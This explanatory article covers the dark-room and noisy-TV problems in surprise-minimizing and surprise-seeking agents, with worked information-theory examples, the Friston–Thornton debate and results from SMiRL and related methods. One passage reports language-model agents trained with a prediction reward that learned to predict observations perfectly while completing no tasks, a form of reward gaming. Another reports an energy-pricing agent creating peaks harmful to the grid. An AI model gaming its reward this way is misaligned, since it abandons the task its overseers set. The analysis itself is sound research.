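# The dark-room problem and the noisy-TV problem: how surprise-minimizing and surprise-seeking agents get stuck

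## Surprise, uncertainty and the two traps

The dark-room problem and the noisy-TV problem are two ways in which an agent that acts on surprise can get stuck. An agent here can be an animal, a robot, a program playing a video game or anything else that receives observations, has a model of what produces them and chooses what to do next. According to some theories of the brain, such an agent acts to keep its surprise low. Some designers of learning machines do the reverse and reward the agent for finding surprise, so that it will explore. An agent that follows only one of these rules can reach a place it has no reason to leave.

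The dark-room problem concerns agents that minimize surprise by choosing every action to make the next observation as predictable as possible. An unlit, silent, empty room gives the same observation at every moment, so such an agent would have no reason to leave. An animal that behaved this way would starve. The problem is best known as an objection to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things can be described as minimizing variational free energy, a computable quantity that is never less than the surprise of an observation. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

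The noisy-TV problem concerns agents that seek surprise. A designer who wants a robot to explore may reward it for every observation that its model failed to predict. In most places this reward shrinks as the robot learns. Once it can predict how a door works, for example, it moves on. But watching a television that shows static never makes the next frame easier to predict, so the reward doesn't fall and the robot stays. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control, and they describe robust exploration near such a source of noise as an open problem.

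Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had worked on artificial curiosity since 1991, discussed both cases in a 2007 lecture, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*. He described one agent that always stays in the dark and another that sits in front of a screen full of white noise. Everything the first agent has seen fits in a short description, but the white noise can't be described in anything shorter than the data itself. Schmidhuber called both histories uninteresting and said that neither should be rewarded.

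### Surprisal and entropy

In everyday speech surprise is a feeling. In this literature it is usually a number, and Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that title, notes that writers often prefer the word "surprisal" to guard against confusion. The surprisal of an observation o is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to it:

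surprisal(o) = −log₂ p(o)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An observation that the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1000 gives about 10. Other measures of surprise exist, and *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) covers several of them alongside surprisal, which it calls "Shannon surprise". "Surprise" without qualification means surprisal throughout.

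Surprisal depends on the agent's model as much as on the event. A blank wall has a surprisal of 0 bits for an agent that was certain of seeing one and 6.6 bits for an agent that gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance. One of the main replies to the dark-room objection uses this fact.

Engineers often measure squared prediction error instead of the surprisal that theorists use. If a model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, the two differ only by a constant and a scale factor. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines its agents' reward as surprisal and computes it as mean squared error.

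Their reward is intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it from its own experience and not from success at a task. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, more commonly relies on extrinsic reward, such as one point for reaching the exit of a maze. Designers often add the two together, with a weight on the intrinsic part. In a preliminary test on five Atari games, Burda and colleagues gave extrinsic reward a weight of 1 and intrinsic reward a weight of 0.01. A small intrinsic weight slows the trap down but doesn't remove it. At 0.01, a screen that gives 2 bits of surprise per look would add 0.02 to the reward each time, so fifty looks at the static would earn as much as reaching the exit of the maze.

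Entropy is average surprisal. To compute it, one multiplies the surprisal of each possible observation by its probability and adds up the results:

H(o) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails has a surprisal of 3.322 bits. The coin's entropy is the average surprisal, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

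In a stable world, the long-run average surprise of an agent whose probabilities are correct equals the entropy of its observations. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) describe the free energy principle as requiring a biological system to minimize its long-term average surprise in order to stay within the bounds that keep it alive. The dark-room worry follows almost immediately if one forgets that this average depends on a model.

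### Divergence and information gain

An agent whose probabilities are wrong meets more surprise than it needs to. Suppose that a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the agent takes it to be fair. Every toss then has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, where an agent with the right odds would average 0.469. The excess of 0.531 bits is the divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the true distribution p from the model's distribution q:

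D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂ (p / q)

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the general rule that the average surprisal under a model equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence between the data distribution and the model's. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions agree, and can change if the two are swapped. If the coin is fair but the agent believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.737 bits.

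The same measure can compare an agent's beliefs before and after an observation, but this requires the agent to have beliefs about something other than the observation itself. These beliefs come from a generative model, which is the agent's probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. The model consists of a prior p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s, and a likelihood p(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation o in each state.

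Two coins show what the extra layer adds. The agent knows that the first coin is fair and that the second is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, which it considers equally likely. It therefore predicts even odds for the first toss of either coin, and whatever comes up has a surprisal of 1 bit. But after one toss of the trick coin, the agent knows which kind it is and can predict every later toss with certainty, whereas tossing the fair coin doesn't improve its predictions at all.

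Information gain measures this difference as the divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs about the hidden state, D(p(s | o) ‖ p(s)). For the trick coin it is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, and for the fair coin it is 0. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who study visual attention, call the same quantity Bayesian surprise. They used a television to illustrate how it differs from surprisal, an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes as the "snow-screen paradox". When static first replaces a programme, the viewer learns something, perhaps that the signal has failed. Each later frame is as improbable as the first, pixel for pixel, but barely changes the viewer's beliefs about the set.

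The coins also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world and more data cannot remove it. More data can remove uncertainty about the trick coin, which is epistemic because it comes from the agent's ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) define the two terms in nearly these words in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, their survey of confidence estimation in neural networks.

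### How predicted entropy splits

Most situations mix the two kinds, and a short piece of algebra shows how much of each an observation carries. Bayes' rule, rearranged, holds for every hidden state s that the observation o does not rule out:

p(o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(s | o)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ p(o) = log₂ [p(s | o) / p(s)] − log₂ p(o | s)

Averaging both sides over the agent's new beliefs p(s | o) leaves the left side unchanged, because it does not contain s. The first term on the right becomes the information gain, and the second becomes the average surprisal that the observation would still have had for someone who knew the hidden state. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses the identity in this form for one observation at a time.

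An agent choosing where to go has not made its observation yet. It can average once more, over all the observations it predicts, and the result is the equation on which much of the later argument depends:

H(o) = expected information gain + H(o | s)

The left side is the entropy of the predicted observation. The term H(o | s) is the noise that would remain if the hidden state were known. For the fair coin, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the trick coin, it is 1 = 1 + 0.

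In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the arithmetic as a trivial result of information theory, but dispute reading the two terms as measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. One of their examples is a coin of unknown bias. An agent that considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely is, on a common view, as ignorant about the coin as it could be. The entropy of its prediction for the next toss is 1 bit, of which only 0.279 bits is expected information gain. The owner of the trick coin, who has narrowed the bias down to two possibilities, has an expected information gain of 1 bit. A measure of ignorance should give the first agent the higher score.

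The objection matters less for an exploring agent than for a program that has to report how unsure it is. The explorer needs to know how much it will learn from the next observation, and it does learn less from a single toss when the coin's bias could lie anywhere on a scale than when the bias must be one of two extremes. But the number does not measure everything the agent does not know.

Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another. Suppose that a computer program generates the noisy television's static from a short starting number. An agent whose model cannot represent the program will treat every frame as noise, but an agent that can represent it might work out the starting number and predict the screen perfectly. What counts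 as noise in H(o | s) therefore depends on which hidden states the model includes.

### A world of four rooms

A world with four rooms is enough to test an objective against both traps. At each step the agent enters one of the rooms or stays where it is, and each visit gives one observation.

- The dark room always shows a blank.
- The static room shows one of four patterns, each with probability 1/4 and independently of what came before.
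- The clue room shows one of two symbols. A hidden bit, which never changes, determines the more likely one: the symbol matches the bit with probability 0.9.
- The kitchen always gives a meal.

The agent knows all these rules, including the odds in the static room. The only thing it does not know is the value of the hidden bit, and it starts by giving 0 and 1 equal probability. For a first visit to each room the scores, in bits, are these:

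| Room | Predicted entropy | Expected information gain | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clue room | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the rows for the blank and the meal, the outcome is certain, so there is no entropy to divide. Four equally likely patterns have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, all of it noise because the patterns don't depend on anything hidden.

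In the clue room the agent expects either symbol with probability 0.5, which makes the predicted entropy 1 bit. Say that it enters and sees the symbol for 1. By Bayes' rule its belief that the hidden bit is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the information gain is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

The symbol for 0 would have moved the agent's beliefs equally far in the other direction, so the expected gain is also 0.531 bits. An agent that already knew the bit would still see the wrong symbol one time in ten, and the entropy of that error is 0.469 bits, the same as for the nine-in-ten coin. The agent can therefore learn from 0.531 bits of the clue room's 1 bit, and the remaining 0.469 bits are noise.

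The learnable part shrinks with repeated visits. After one visit, the agent expects to see the same symbol again with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the predicted entropy of a second visit is 0.680 bits. Noise still accounts for 0.469 bits of this, leaving an expected gain of 0.211 bits. As visits accumulate, the gain tends to zero and the predicted entropy settles at 0.469 bits. The expected total gain over all visits is at most 1 bit, the agent's initial uncertainty about the hidden bit. In the static room, a hundred visits provide 200 bits of surprise on average, but the agent learns nothing from them.

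### One quantity with two signs

An agent that minimizes surprise picks the room with the lowest predicted entropy. The dark room and the kitchen both have zero, so it has no basis for choosing between them, even though only the kitchen has a meal. An agent that seeks surprise picks the room with the highest predicted entropy, which is the static room. Neither agent has a reason to enter the clue room, the only room where there is anything to learn.

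In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built both kinds of agent from one formula. Their surprise-minimizer receives the reward log p(s) for each new state s, and their surprise-maximizer receives −log p(s). The distribution p is estimated from the states visited so far, so a change of place can be surprising even where nothing is random. In a maze where nothing else moved, the minimizer learned to stand still, while the maximizer travelled around and found the goal. On a map full of randomly moving butterflies, the minimizer caught them, which made its surroundings calmer, while the maximizer avoided them and left them flying. Which sign worked better depended on how much disorder the environment already contained, and a designer may not know that in advance.

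A better model does not help either agent. Burda and colleagues point out that when events are random, a surprise-seeker with a perfect model still expects a reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it will look for the place where that entropy is highest. In the static room, the agent's model is already perfect, yet it still receives a reward of 2 bits per visit. In the dark room, a surprise-minimizer with a perfect model of a blank wall has zero surprise, so it cannot do better anywhere else.

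The traps mirror each other because both objectives score only the total on the left of the equation and ignore how it divides into the terms on the right. The minimizer's objective penalizes the 0.531 bits that an agent could learn in the clue room as heavily as the same amount of static. The seeker's objective rewards the 2 bits of static almost four times as much as those 0.531 bits of learning.

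An agent that scored the rooms only by expected information gain would go to the clue room first. Once it was sure of the hidden bit, however, all four rooms would score zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the kitchen to the dark room. A designer needs an objective that keeps the agent from getting stuck in either the dark room or the static room.

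## Testing an agent that only minimizes surprise

The case for avoiding surprise comes from biology. A person's body temperature stays close to 37°C for almost a whole lifetime, and a long spell at 30°C or 43°C is life-threatening. Blood sugar and oxygen have similar limits. A living body therefore spends nearly all its time in a small set of states, so its average surprisal is low if the probabilities come from a model of how its kind normally lives. Under the free energy principle, keeping average surprisal low is the one rule behind perception, learning and action. In his 2012 dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston summarized the rule as "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

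### How free energy bounds surprisal

An agent usually can't calculate how surprising an observation is. The surprisal −log₂ p(o) depends on p(o), and p(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation:

p(o) = Σ p(o | s) p(s)

In the four-room world this sum has two terms, one for each value of the hidden bit. For an animal in a forest it would need a term for every arrangement of predators, food and weather. Variational free energy replaces the sum with something easier. The agent holds approximate beliefs q(s) about the hidden state, in a form simple enough to work with, and computes

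F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Here p(o, s) is the probability that the generative model gives to the observation and the hidden state together. It equals p(s | o) p(o), and putting this into the formula splits F into two parts:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log₂ p(o)

The second part is the surprisal. The first is the divergence between the agent's beliefs and those that Bayes' rule would give it after the observation. A divergence is never negative, so

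F ≥ −log₂ p(o)

with equality only when the agent's beliefs are exactly right by Bayes' rule. An agent that pushes F down therefore pushes down a ceiling on its surprisal, without ever having to calculate the surprisal itself.

Suppose the agent enters the clue room and sees the symbol for 1, which has a surprisal of 1 bit. If the agent keeps its old beliefs, q still gives 0.5 to each value of the hidden bit, while Bayes' rule gives 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.737 bits, so F is 1.737 bits. When the agent updates its beliefs to match Bayes' rule, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to 1 bit. After that, the agent can only lower F by acting to change its next observation.

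Another way of splitting F shows what action contributes:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − Σ q(s) log₂ p(o | s)

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior. The second is the average surprisal of the observation o under its present beliefs. Only the second term contains o, so if the agent's beliefs are held fixed, it can lower F only by acting to find observations that those beliefs already predict well.

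In the dark room, a blank is certain whichever value the hidden bit has, and seeing one gives the agent no reason to change its beliefs, so both terms of the free energy are zero. Free energy can't go any lower, because it is never less than surprisal, which can't be negative here. Replacing surprisal with its computable bound therefore doesn't get the agent out of the room.

### Thornton's dilemma

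The whole calculation assumes a generative model. Chris Thornton, who worked in informatics at the University of Sussex, asked where that model was supposed to come from, though he did not mention a dark room. *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010), his comment on one of Friston's reviews, focuses on the variable that stands for the environmental causes of sensation. The values this variable can take determine what an agent can represent, and Thornton found no rule in Friston's framework for choosing them. An agent could form an internal structure that matched its environment only if it already had one, which he called circular. He also doubted that free energy explained anything that surprise did not already explain.

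In *Some free energy puzzles resolved* (2010), Friston replied that free energy adds something because an agent can quantify it, unlike surprise. He wrote that the generative model fixes the range of possible causes, and that one could regard natural selection as the process that shapes the model. The reply settles the point about calculation, as the derivation above shows. But its explanation of where the model comes from is of little help to an engineer building a robot, because natural selection hasn't shaped the robot's model.

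Two years later, in the dialogue, Thornton turned the worry about circularity into a dilemma. He imagined going to a football match and finding all the players running around the edge of the pitch. This would surprise him only because he expected football, and he could reduce his surprise by deciding that he was at an athletics meeting. Surprise leads to sensible behaviour only when the agent measures it against the right interpretation, so reducing surprise can't explain how the agent came to have that interpretation.

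One escape is to say that the agent has no interpretation and works with raw sensory data, taking the probability of each sensation to be the frequency with which it occurs. Thornton pointed out that such an agent should shut out its senses altogether, or else go to the least stimulating place it can find and never move again. The other escape is to let the agent have any interpretation whatever. The dark room then stops being a problem, since some model will make any place surprising, but the theory becomes true by definition and no behaviour could count against it. (Friston's answer was that evolution has already chosen the model, so that a dark room surprises any animal that did not evolve in one.)

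Thornton described four camera robots that are supposed to film a football match from good angles. All four minimize surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently, and the example is meant to show how much depends on that choice. In it, a blob of pink pixels appears in the top right corner of the picture.

| Robot | What its probabilities depend on | Surprise at the blob | What it does |
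|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | How light falls on solid objects | Intermediate | Moves about to get a sharper view of the blob's edge, and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself | Very low | Nothing, because an image made of blobs is what it most expects |
| MIN3 | The colours of neighbouring pixels | High | Wanders at random until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
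| MIN4 | Events as people understand them | Extremely high | Detects a pink elephant on the pitch and flees |

None of the four agents does the job of filming the match. MIN4 runs away because it has by far the best model of the world. MIN3 gets stuck on a bright checked pattern, which is effectively its dark room. An observer who saw only the agents' behaviour could describe each of them as minimizing surprise, which is why Thornton thought the principle was too uninformative until someone specified the probabilities.

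The same thing happens in the four-room world. Suppose the agent's model registers only whether it is looking at a blank, a patterned screen, a symbol or a meal. The static room now gives "a patterned screen" every time and the clue room gives "a symbol" every time, so all four rooms tie at a surprisal of 0 bits. If the model instead distinguishes the four patterns, the static room goes back to 2 bits and last place, even though the rooms themselves haven't changed.

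### The four rooms scored by surprisal

With the full model, the static room ranks last, with 200 bits of surprise over a hundred visits. The clue room produces 47.9 bits on average over the same number of visits, and all but 1 bit of that is noise. The dark room and the kitchen still tie at zero.

An agent that broke this tie at random at every step would eat about half the time. But the tie holds only if the kitchen never fails. If the cook burns one meal in a hundred, and a burnt meal counts as a different observation, the kitchen's entropy rises to 0.081 bits, and the agent prefers the dark room at every step. Any real source of food is less predictable than a blank wall, so an agent that scored places by surprisal alone, without counting the value of a meal, would choose the wall.

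### SMiRL

Glen Berseth and colleagues built an agent that only minimizes surprise and first posted the work in 2019. Their method, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), gives the agent no points, no goals and no information about what its designers want it to do. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues reused its mechanism in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), as did Hugessen and colleagues in their own work.

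1. At the start of each episode, such as one game of Tetris, the agent resets its density model. This is a probability distribution over states of the world, of a simple kind that the designer picks in advance. It might be a bell curve for each number in the state.
2. After each action the agent reaches a new state s and receives the reward log p(s), where p is the density model's current estimate. Familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones.
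3. The agent adds s to its record of the episode and refits the density model to the whole record.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to increase the total reward.

When the density model consists of bell curves, the reward for each number in the state is, apart from a constant,

−log σ − (s − μ)² / (2σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values recorded so far. The second term penalizes the agent for straying from its average. The first penalizes it for having ranged widely in the past. Since average surprisal under any model is at least as large as the true entropy, an agent that maximizes this reward pushes down an upper bound on the entropy of the states it visits.

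The reward for a given state changes during the episode as the density model changes. A policy that received only the current state as input would have no way to account for this. Berseth and colleagues therefore added the density model's parameters and the number of states recorded so far to the agent's input, so the policy can learn how its current actions will change the density model.

In the four-room world, a simple SMiRL-like agent could count its observations. It would start all eight possible ones (a blank, four patterns, two symbols and a meal) at a count of 1 and give each a probability in proportion to its count. After eight steps in the static room, having seen each pattern twice, it gives a pattern 3 counts out of 16, a surprisal of 2.4 bits, and a blank 1 count out of 16, a surprisal of 4 bits. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stay with the static. But every blank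 makes the next one more probable, and the first five blanks would have surprisals of 4, 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 2 bits. From the fourth step onwards, the dark room is less surprising than the static room, and within nine steps the agent's total surprisal is lower than if it had stayed. A policy that sees the counts can learn to accept the higher surprisal of the first few steps.

After nine blanks, the agent also has no reason to go to the kitchen, because another blank would carry 1.3 bits of surprise and a first meal 4.6 bits. If it had gone to the kitchen first, meals would have become just as unsurprising. The two rooms start out tied, but an agent that learns its probabilities from its own history keeps choosing whichever room it happened to visit first.

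This is almost exactly the agent that Thornton described, one that judges how probable something is by how often it has experienced it. He predicted that such an agent would behave very stupidly, but this one behaved rather well in Berseth and colleagues' experiments.

In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the player does, and a player who ignores them soon faces a tall, irregular stack unlike anything earlier in the game. AIhub's *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020) shows that, as an episode goes on, the density model comes to assign high probability to blocks mainly in the bottom row. The agent therefore gets more reward when it clears rows and keeps the board low. It learned to play the game properly with no reward for doing so. In Haunted House, a maze with enemies, the agent learned to get away from them. Berseth and colleagues also reported that agents played the shooting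 game Doom successfully and that a simulated humanoid learned to avoid falling. When they added the surprise-minimizing reward to an ordinary task reward, the agents learned the task faster.

### Stable and unstable environments

All of these worlds are unstable, so an agent that does nothing soon reaches states it hasn't met before. Pieces pile up, enemies arrive and a humanoid that doesn't balance falls over. The agent has to act to keep things familiar, and in these games that is much the same as playing well. In a stable world, nothing changes while the agent is idle, so idleness already earns the highest reward. Berseth and colleagues specified unstable environments in the title of their SMiRL paper and conceded that the method may find trivial solutions in static ones.

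Berseth repeated the concession as a co-author of later papers. Fickinger and colleagues wrote that in low-entropy environments a surprise-minimizer can satisfy its objective without learning any behaviour, citing the dark-room dialogue. Hugessen and colleagues found that in the maze where their surprise-minimizer stood still, its surprise was only slightly lower than a randomly moving agent's, because there was hardly any disorder to remove. Both groups responded with methods that alternate between seeking and avoiding surprise.

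In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (July 2026), Furutanpey and Dustdar ran SMiRL again in small versions of the butterfly map and the maze that Hugessen and colleagues had used. Each is a ten-by-ten grid, with episodes of 100 steps. They trained every learning agent 15 times from different random starting points. For comparison, they included two methods that seek novelty. Disagreement rewards the agent for reaching places where the predictions of several models differ. Random network distillation (RND) rewards it for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network.

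| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Share of maze episodes reaching the exit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

In the maze, SMiRL at its best reached the exit in 1% of episodes, while both novelty-seeking agents reached it every time. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute SMiRL's failure to the dark-room mechanism. They add that Friston's solution, which relies on expectations supplied by evolution, is unavailable to an agent whose reward contains no preferences.

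The results in the butterfly column are less favorable to SMiRL than those in the earlier papers. Minimizing surprise should help in this unstable world, but SMiRL caught only 18% more butterflies than a random walk and fewer than RND. The comparison is limited because Furutanpey and Dustdar used each method's published default settings without tuning them for the task. Hugessen and colleagues had also found that avoiding butterflies on a small map is as hard as catching them, so the small version separates the two kinds of agent less well than a large one. Still, SMiRL seems to need an unstable environment to do anything useful, and even there it may not do better than its rivals.

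Instability doesn't give the agent a reason to eat either. Suppose the door of the dark room sometimes blows open and lets in light from the static room until the agent shuts it. A surprise-minimizer would learn to shut the door, and might become very good at it. An observer could take this for purposeful behaviour, but the agent would be as hungry as before. In Tetris, the familiar state happens to be the desirable one. A designer who relies on surprise minimization has to check that this is also true in the new environment.

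### Surprise minimization as a secondary reward

Designers can also add a little surprise minimization to a task reward. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) did this in a simulated office building in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*. Their agent sets the electricity prices that office workers see each hour, and its main reward is for lowering the building's energy bill. They added the SMiRL reward with an adjustable weight, so the agent was also rewarded when consumption resembled that of previous days.

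With the SMiRL reward weighted at 0.12, the agent settled on a good policy after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 for an agent without it. Both ended with the same energy reward. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 and above, the agent did worse than with no SMiRL reward and got stuck at an inferior policy. Arnold and colleagues took this as a hint that too much surprise minimization hinders exploration. They found the narrow useful range by trial and error.

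As a side effect, their successful agent shifted the workers' consumption from the expensive hours to the time just before them, day after day. This was cheap for the building and highly predictable, but the resulting peaks would be bad for the electricity grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues blamed this more on the simulation, which did not charge the agent for peaks, than on SMiRL.

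In their simulation a small weight had a small effect, but Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a case where a small weight had a large one. Wang trained language models of three sizes to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A completed task earned 10 points and a failed one earned none. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a reward for prediction. At each step the model stated what it expected to observe next, and a program scored the prediction against the actual observation. The reward was the improvement in accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by a weight λ of 0.1. Over an episode these improvements add up to the difference between the last accuracy and the first, so the extra reward can't exceed 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for completing a task.

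The middle-sized model reached a success rate of 34% after 25 training steps, but its success began to fall at about step 45 and was zero by step 85. The smallest model reached zero at step 30 and the largest at step 65. All three ended up predicting their next observation perfectly while using all 50 moves of every episode and completing no tasks. Wang called this a dark room that had arisen from training itself.

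The cause lay in how the training algorithm compares attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model try the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, the attempts differ mainly in the prediction reward. Write s for the total improvement in accuracy in one attempt, s̄ for the group's average and σ for its standard deviation. The score for that attempt is then

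λ(s − s̄) / (λσ) = (s − s̄) / σ

and the weight has cancelled. A reward of at most 0.1 points now drives learning at full strength. It favours attempts that stayed where things were easy to predict, which makes success rarer, which makes groups of failed attempts more common. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the model collapsed at all three.

The collapse did not occur without the division by the standard deviation. The middle-sized model then succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 52.6% when trained the same way without a prediction reward, so rewarding predictability did not help either. The collapse is therefore evidence about prediction rewards combined with this kind of normalization, and weaker evidence about prediction rewards in general. Timing also mattered. When Wang withdrew the prediction reward early, while success was still rising, the model finished at 40%.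 When Wang lowered it to zero more slowly, success had already begun to fall, and it did not recover during about thirty further steps of training on the task reward alone.

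## Choosing the agent's prior expectations

An agent that learns its probabilities from its own history gets used to whatever room it is in. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem is that animals instead measure surprise against expectations they are born with. An animal that expects food, company and changing light will find an unlit, empty room very surprising, even if nothing in it ever changes.

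### Surprise relative to a model

In his dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston framed the reply as a distinction between H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, and H(s | m), their average surprise for an agent with the model m. (His s is the o of the earlier formulas.) A dark room minimizes H(s), but the free energy principle concerns H(s | m), which is low in a dark room only for an agent whose model predicts one.

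The rule that gave the cost of mistaking a biased coin for a fair one also connects these two quantities:

H(s | m) = H(s) + D(p ‖ m)

Here p is the actual distribution of sensations. Turning off the light removes the first term but can make the second very large. For the agent that gave a blank wall a one-in-a-hundred chance, each sight of the blank wall produces 6.6 bits of surprise, even though the sensations in the room have no entropy.

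Friston's example was a spectator who arrives at a football match and finds the ground empty. The scene has low entropy because hardly anything moves, but the spectator is surprised until they find an explanation, such as having come a day early. However, that explanation removes the surprise without the spectator leaving, much as Thornton could remove his by deciding that he was at an athletics meeting. An agent in a dark room might also explain away its surprise and stay there.

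Some animals live in the dark, such as the troglophiles Friston pointed to, which have evolved to find their way around caves. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* that a bat might expect to spend long periods in a dark room, though a human would not. The free-energy principle therefore doesn't rule out dark-room agents. According to Friston, they "can only exist if they can exist", meaning if some creature can survive in the dark indefinitely. He added that the tautology was deliberate and that natural selection rests on the same one, since an animal is here because it is fit and counts as fit because it is here. He called the principle a characterization of living systems, not a mechanism.

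On this account, natural selection shapes the agent's expectations. It lowers surprise over many generations by changing the kind of model that individuals are born with. Friston counted the body as part of this model. For example, a light-sensitive cell that responds only to certain wavelengths amounts to an assumption about what light there will be.

### Prior preferences in the four rooms

Theorists of active inference, the account of action based on the free energy principle, represent such expectations as prior preferences, a probability distribution over observations that describes what the agent expects, and so in effect wants, to observe. Preferred outcomes have a higher probability in the model, as *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains, so an agent that minimizes surprise also brings about what it prefers.

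Suppose that the agent in the four-room world has these preferences:

- a meal: 1/2
- a blank: 1/8
- each of the two clue symbols: 1/8
- each of the four static patterns: 1/32

The eight probabilities add up to 1. The agent still knows how the rooms work, but it now scores each room by the average surprisal of the room's observations under the preferences. A meal has a surprisal of −log₂ (1/2) = 1 bit, a blank or a clue symbol has 3 bits, and a static pattern has 5.

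| Room | Entropy | Divergence from preferences | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Static room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Clue room | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dark room and the kitchen no longer tie. Over a hundred steps, the expected surprise is 100 bits in the kitchen and 300 in the dark room, all of it divergence. The kitchen also no longer has to be perfectly reliable. Suppose the cook burns one meal in a hundred, and the preferences split the meal's probability of 1/2 into 31/64 for a good meal and 1/64 for a burnt one. The kitchen's expected surprise is then about 1.1 bits per step, still far less than the dark room's 3.

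However, the agent never leaves the kitchen, even though its preferences gave a meal a probability of only one half. An agent that expects variety won't seek it if it scores each step separately, because the most probable observation always gets the best score. Friston said in the dialogue that real animals' models must include wandering from one state to another. To represent this, the preferences would have to depend on the agent's condition or its recent actions.

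Swapping two of the agent's prior probabilities turns it into a cave dweller. If a blank has probability 1/2 and a meal 1/8, the agent's surprise is 1 bit per step in the dark room and 3 bits in the kitchen, so it stays in the dark. It would also starve, since this room, unlike a real cave, contains no food. The score doesn't reflect this, because the cave dweller in the dark room and the first agent in the kitchen both score exactly 1 bit per step.

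In the four-room world, an agent certain of seeing blanks and an agent certain of getting meals would both reach zero average free energy. This is awkward for Friston's claim that only one model has the lowest average free energy in any given environment, and that evolution selects it. Natural selection would favour the agent that eats, but average surprise can reflect this only if the model includes expectations about the agent's own body.

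*Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) points out that one can treat a reward function as the logarithm of prior preferences, and vice versa, and that adding a constant makes no difference. Adding 3 to each log-probability in the first set of preferences gives 2 points for a meal, 0 for a blank or a clue symbol, and −2 for a static pattern. An agent that maximizes its average points ranks the rooms in the same order as the surprise-minimizing agent, so the preferences get the surprise-minimizer out of the dark room by acting as a reward function.

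Designers usually choose an agent's prior expectations by hand. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) aims to build in as little structure as possible. Its simulated agent has to find food to keep up its energy, and it prefers all combinations of place and energy level equally, except those in which it has run out of energy, which get a low probability. Bruineberg and colleagues needed more structure to get a simulated agent across a grid of 64 squares to a target. They put a penalty of 32 in the agent's prior preferences on places it was unlikely to reach from its starting point, and favoured places from which the target was easy to reach. They called the form of these preferences somewhat arbitrary but fairly intuitive.

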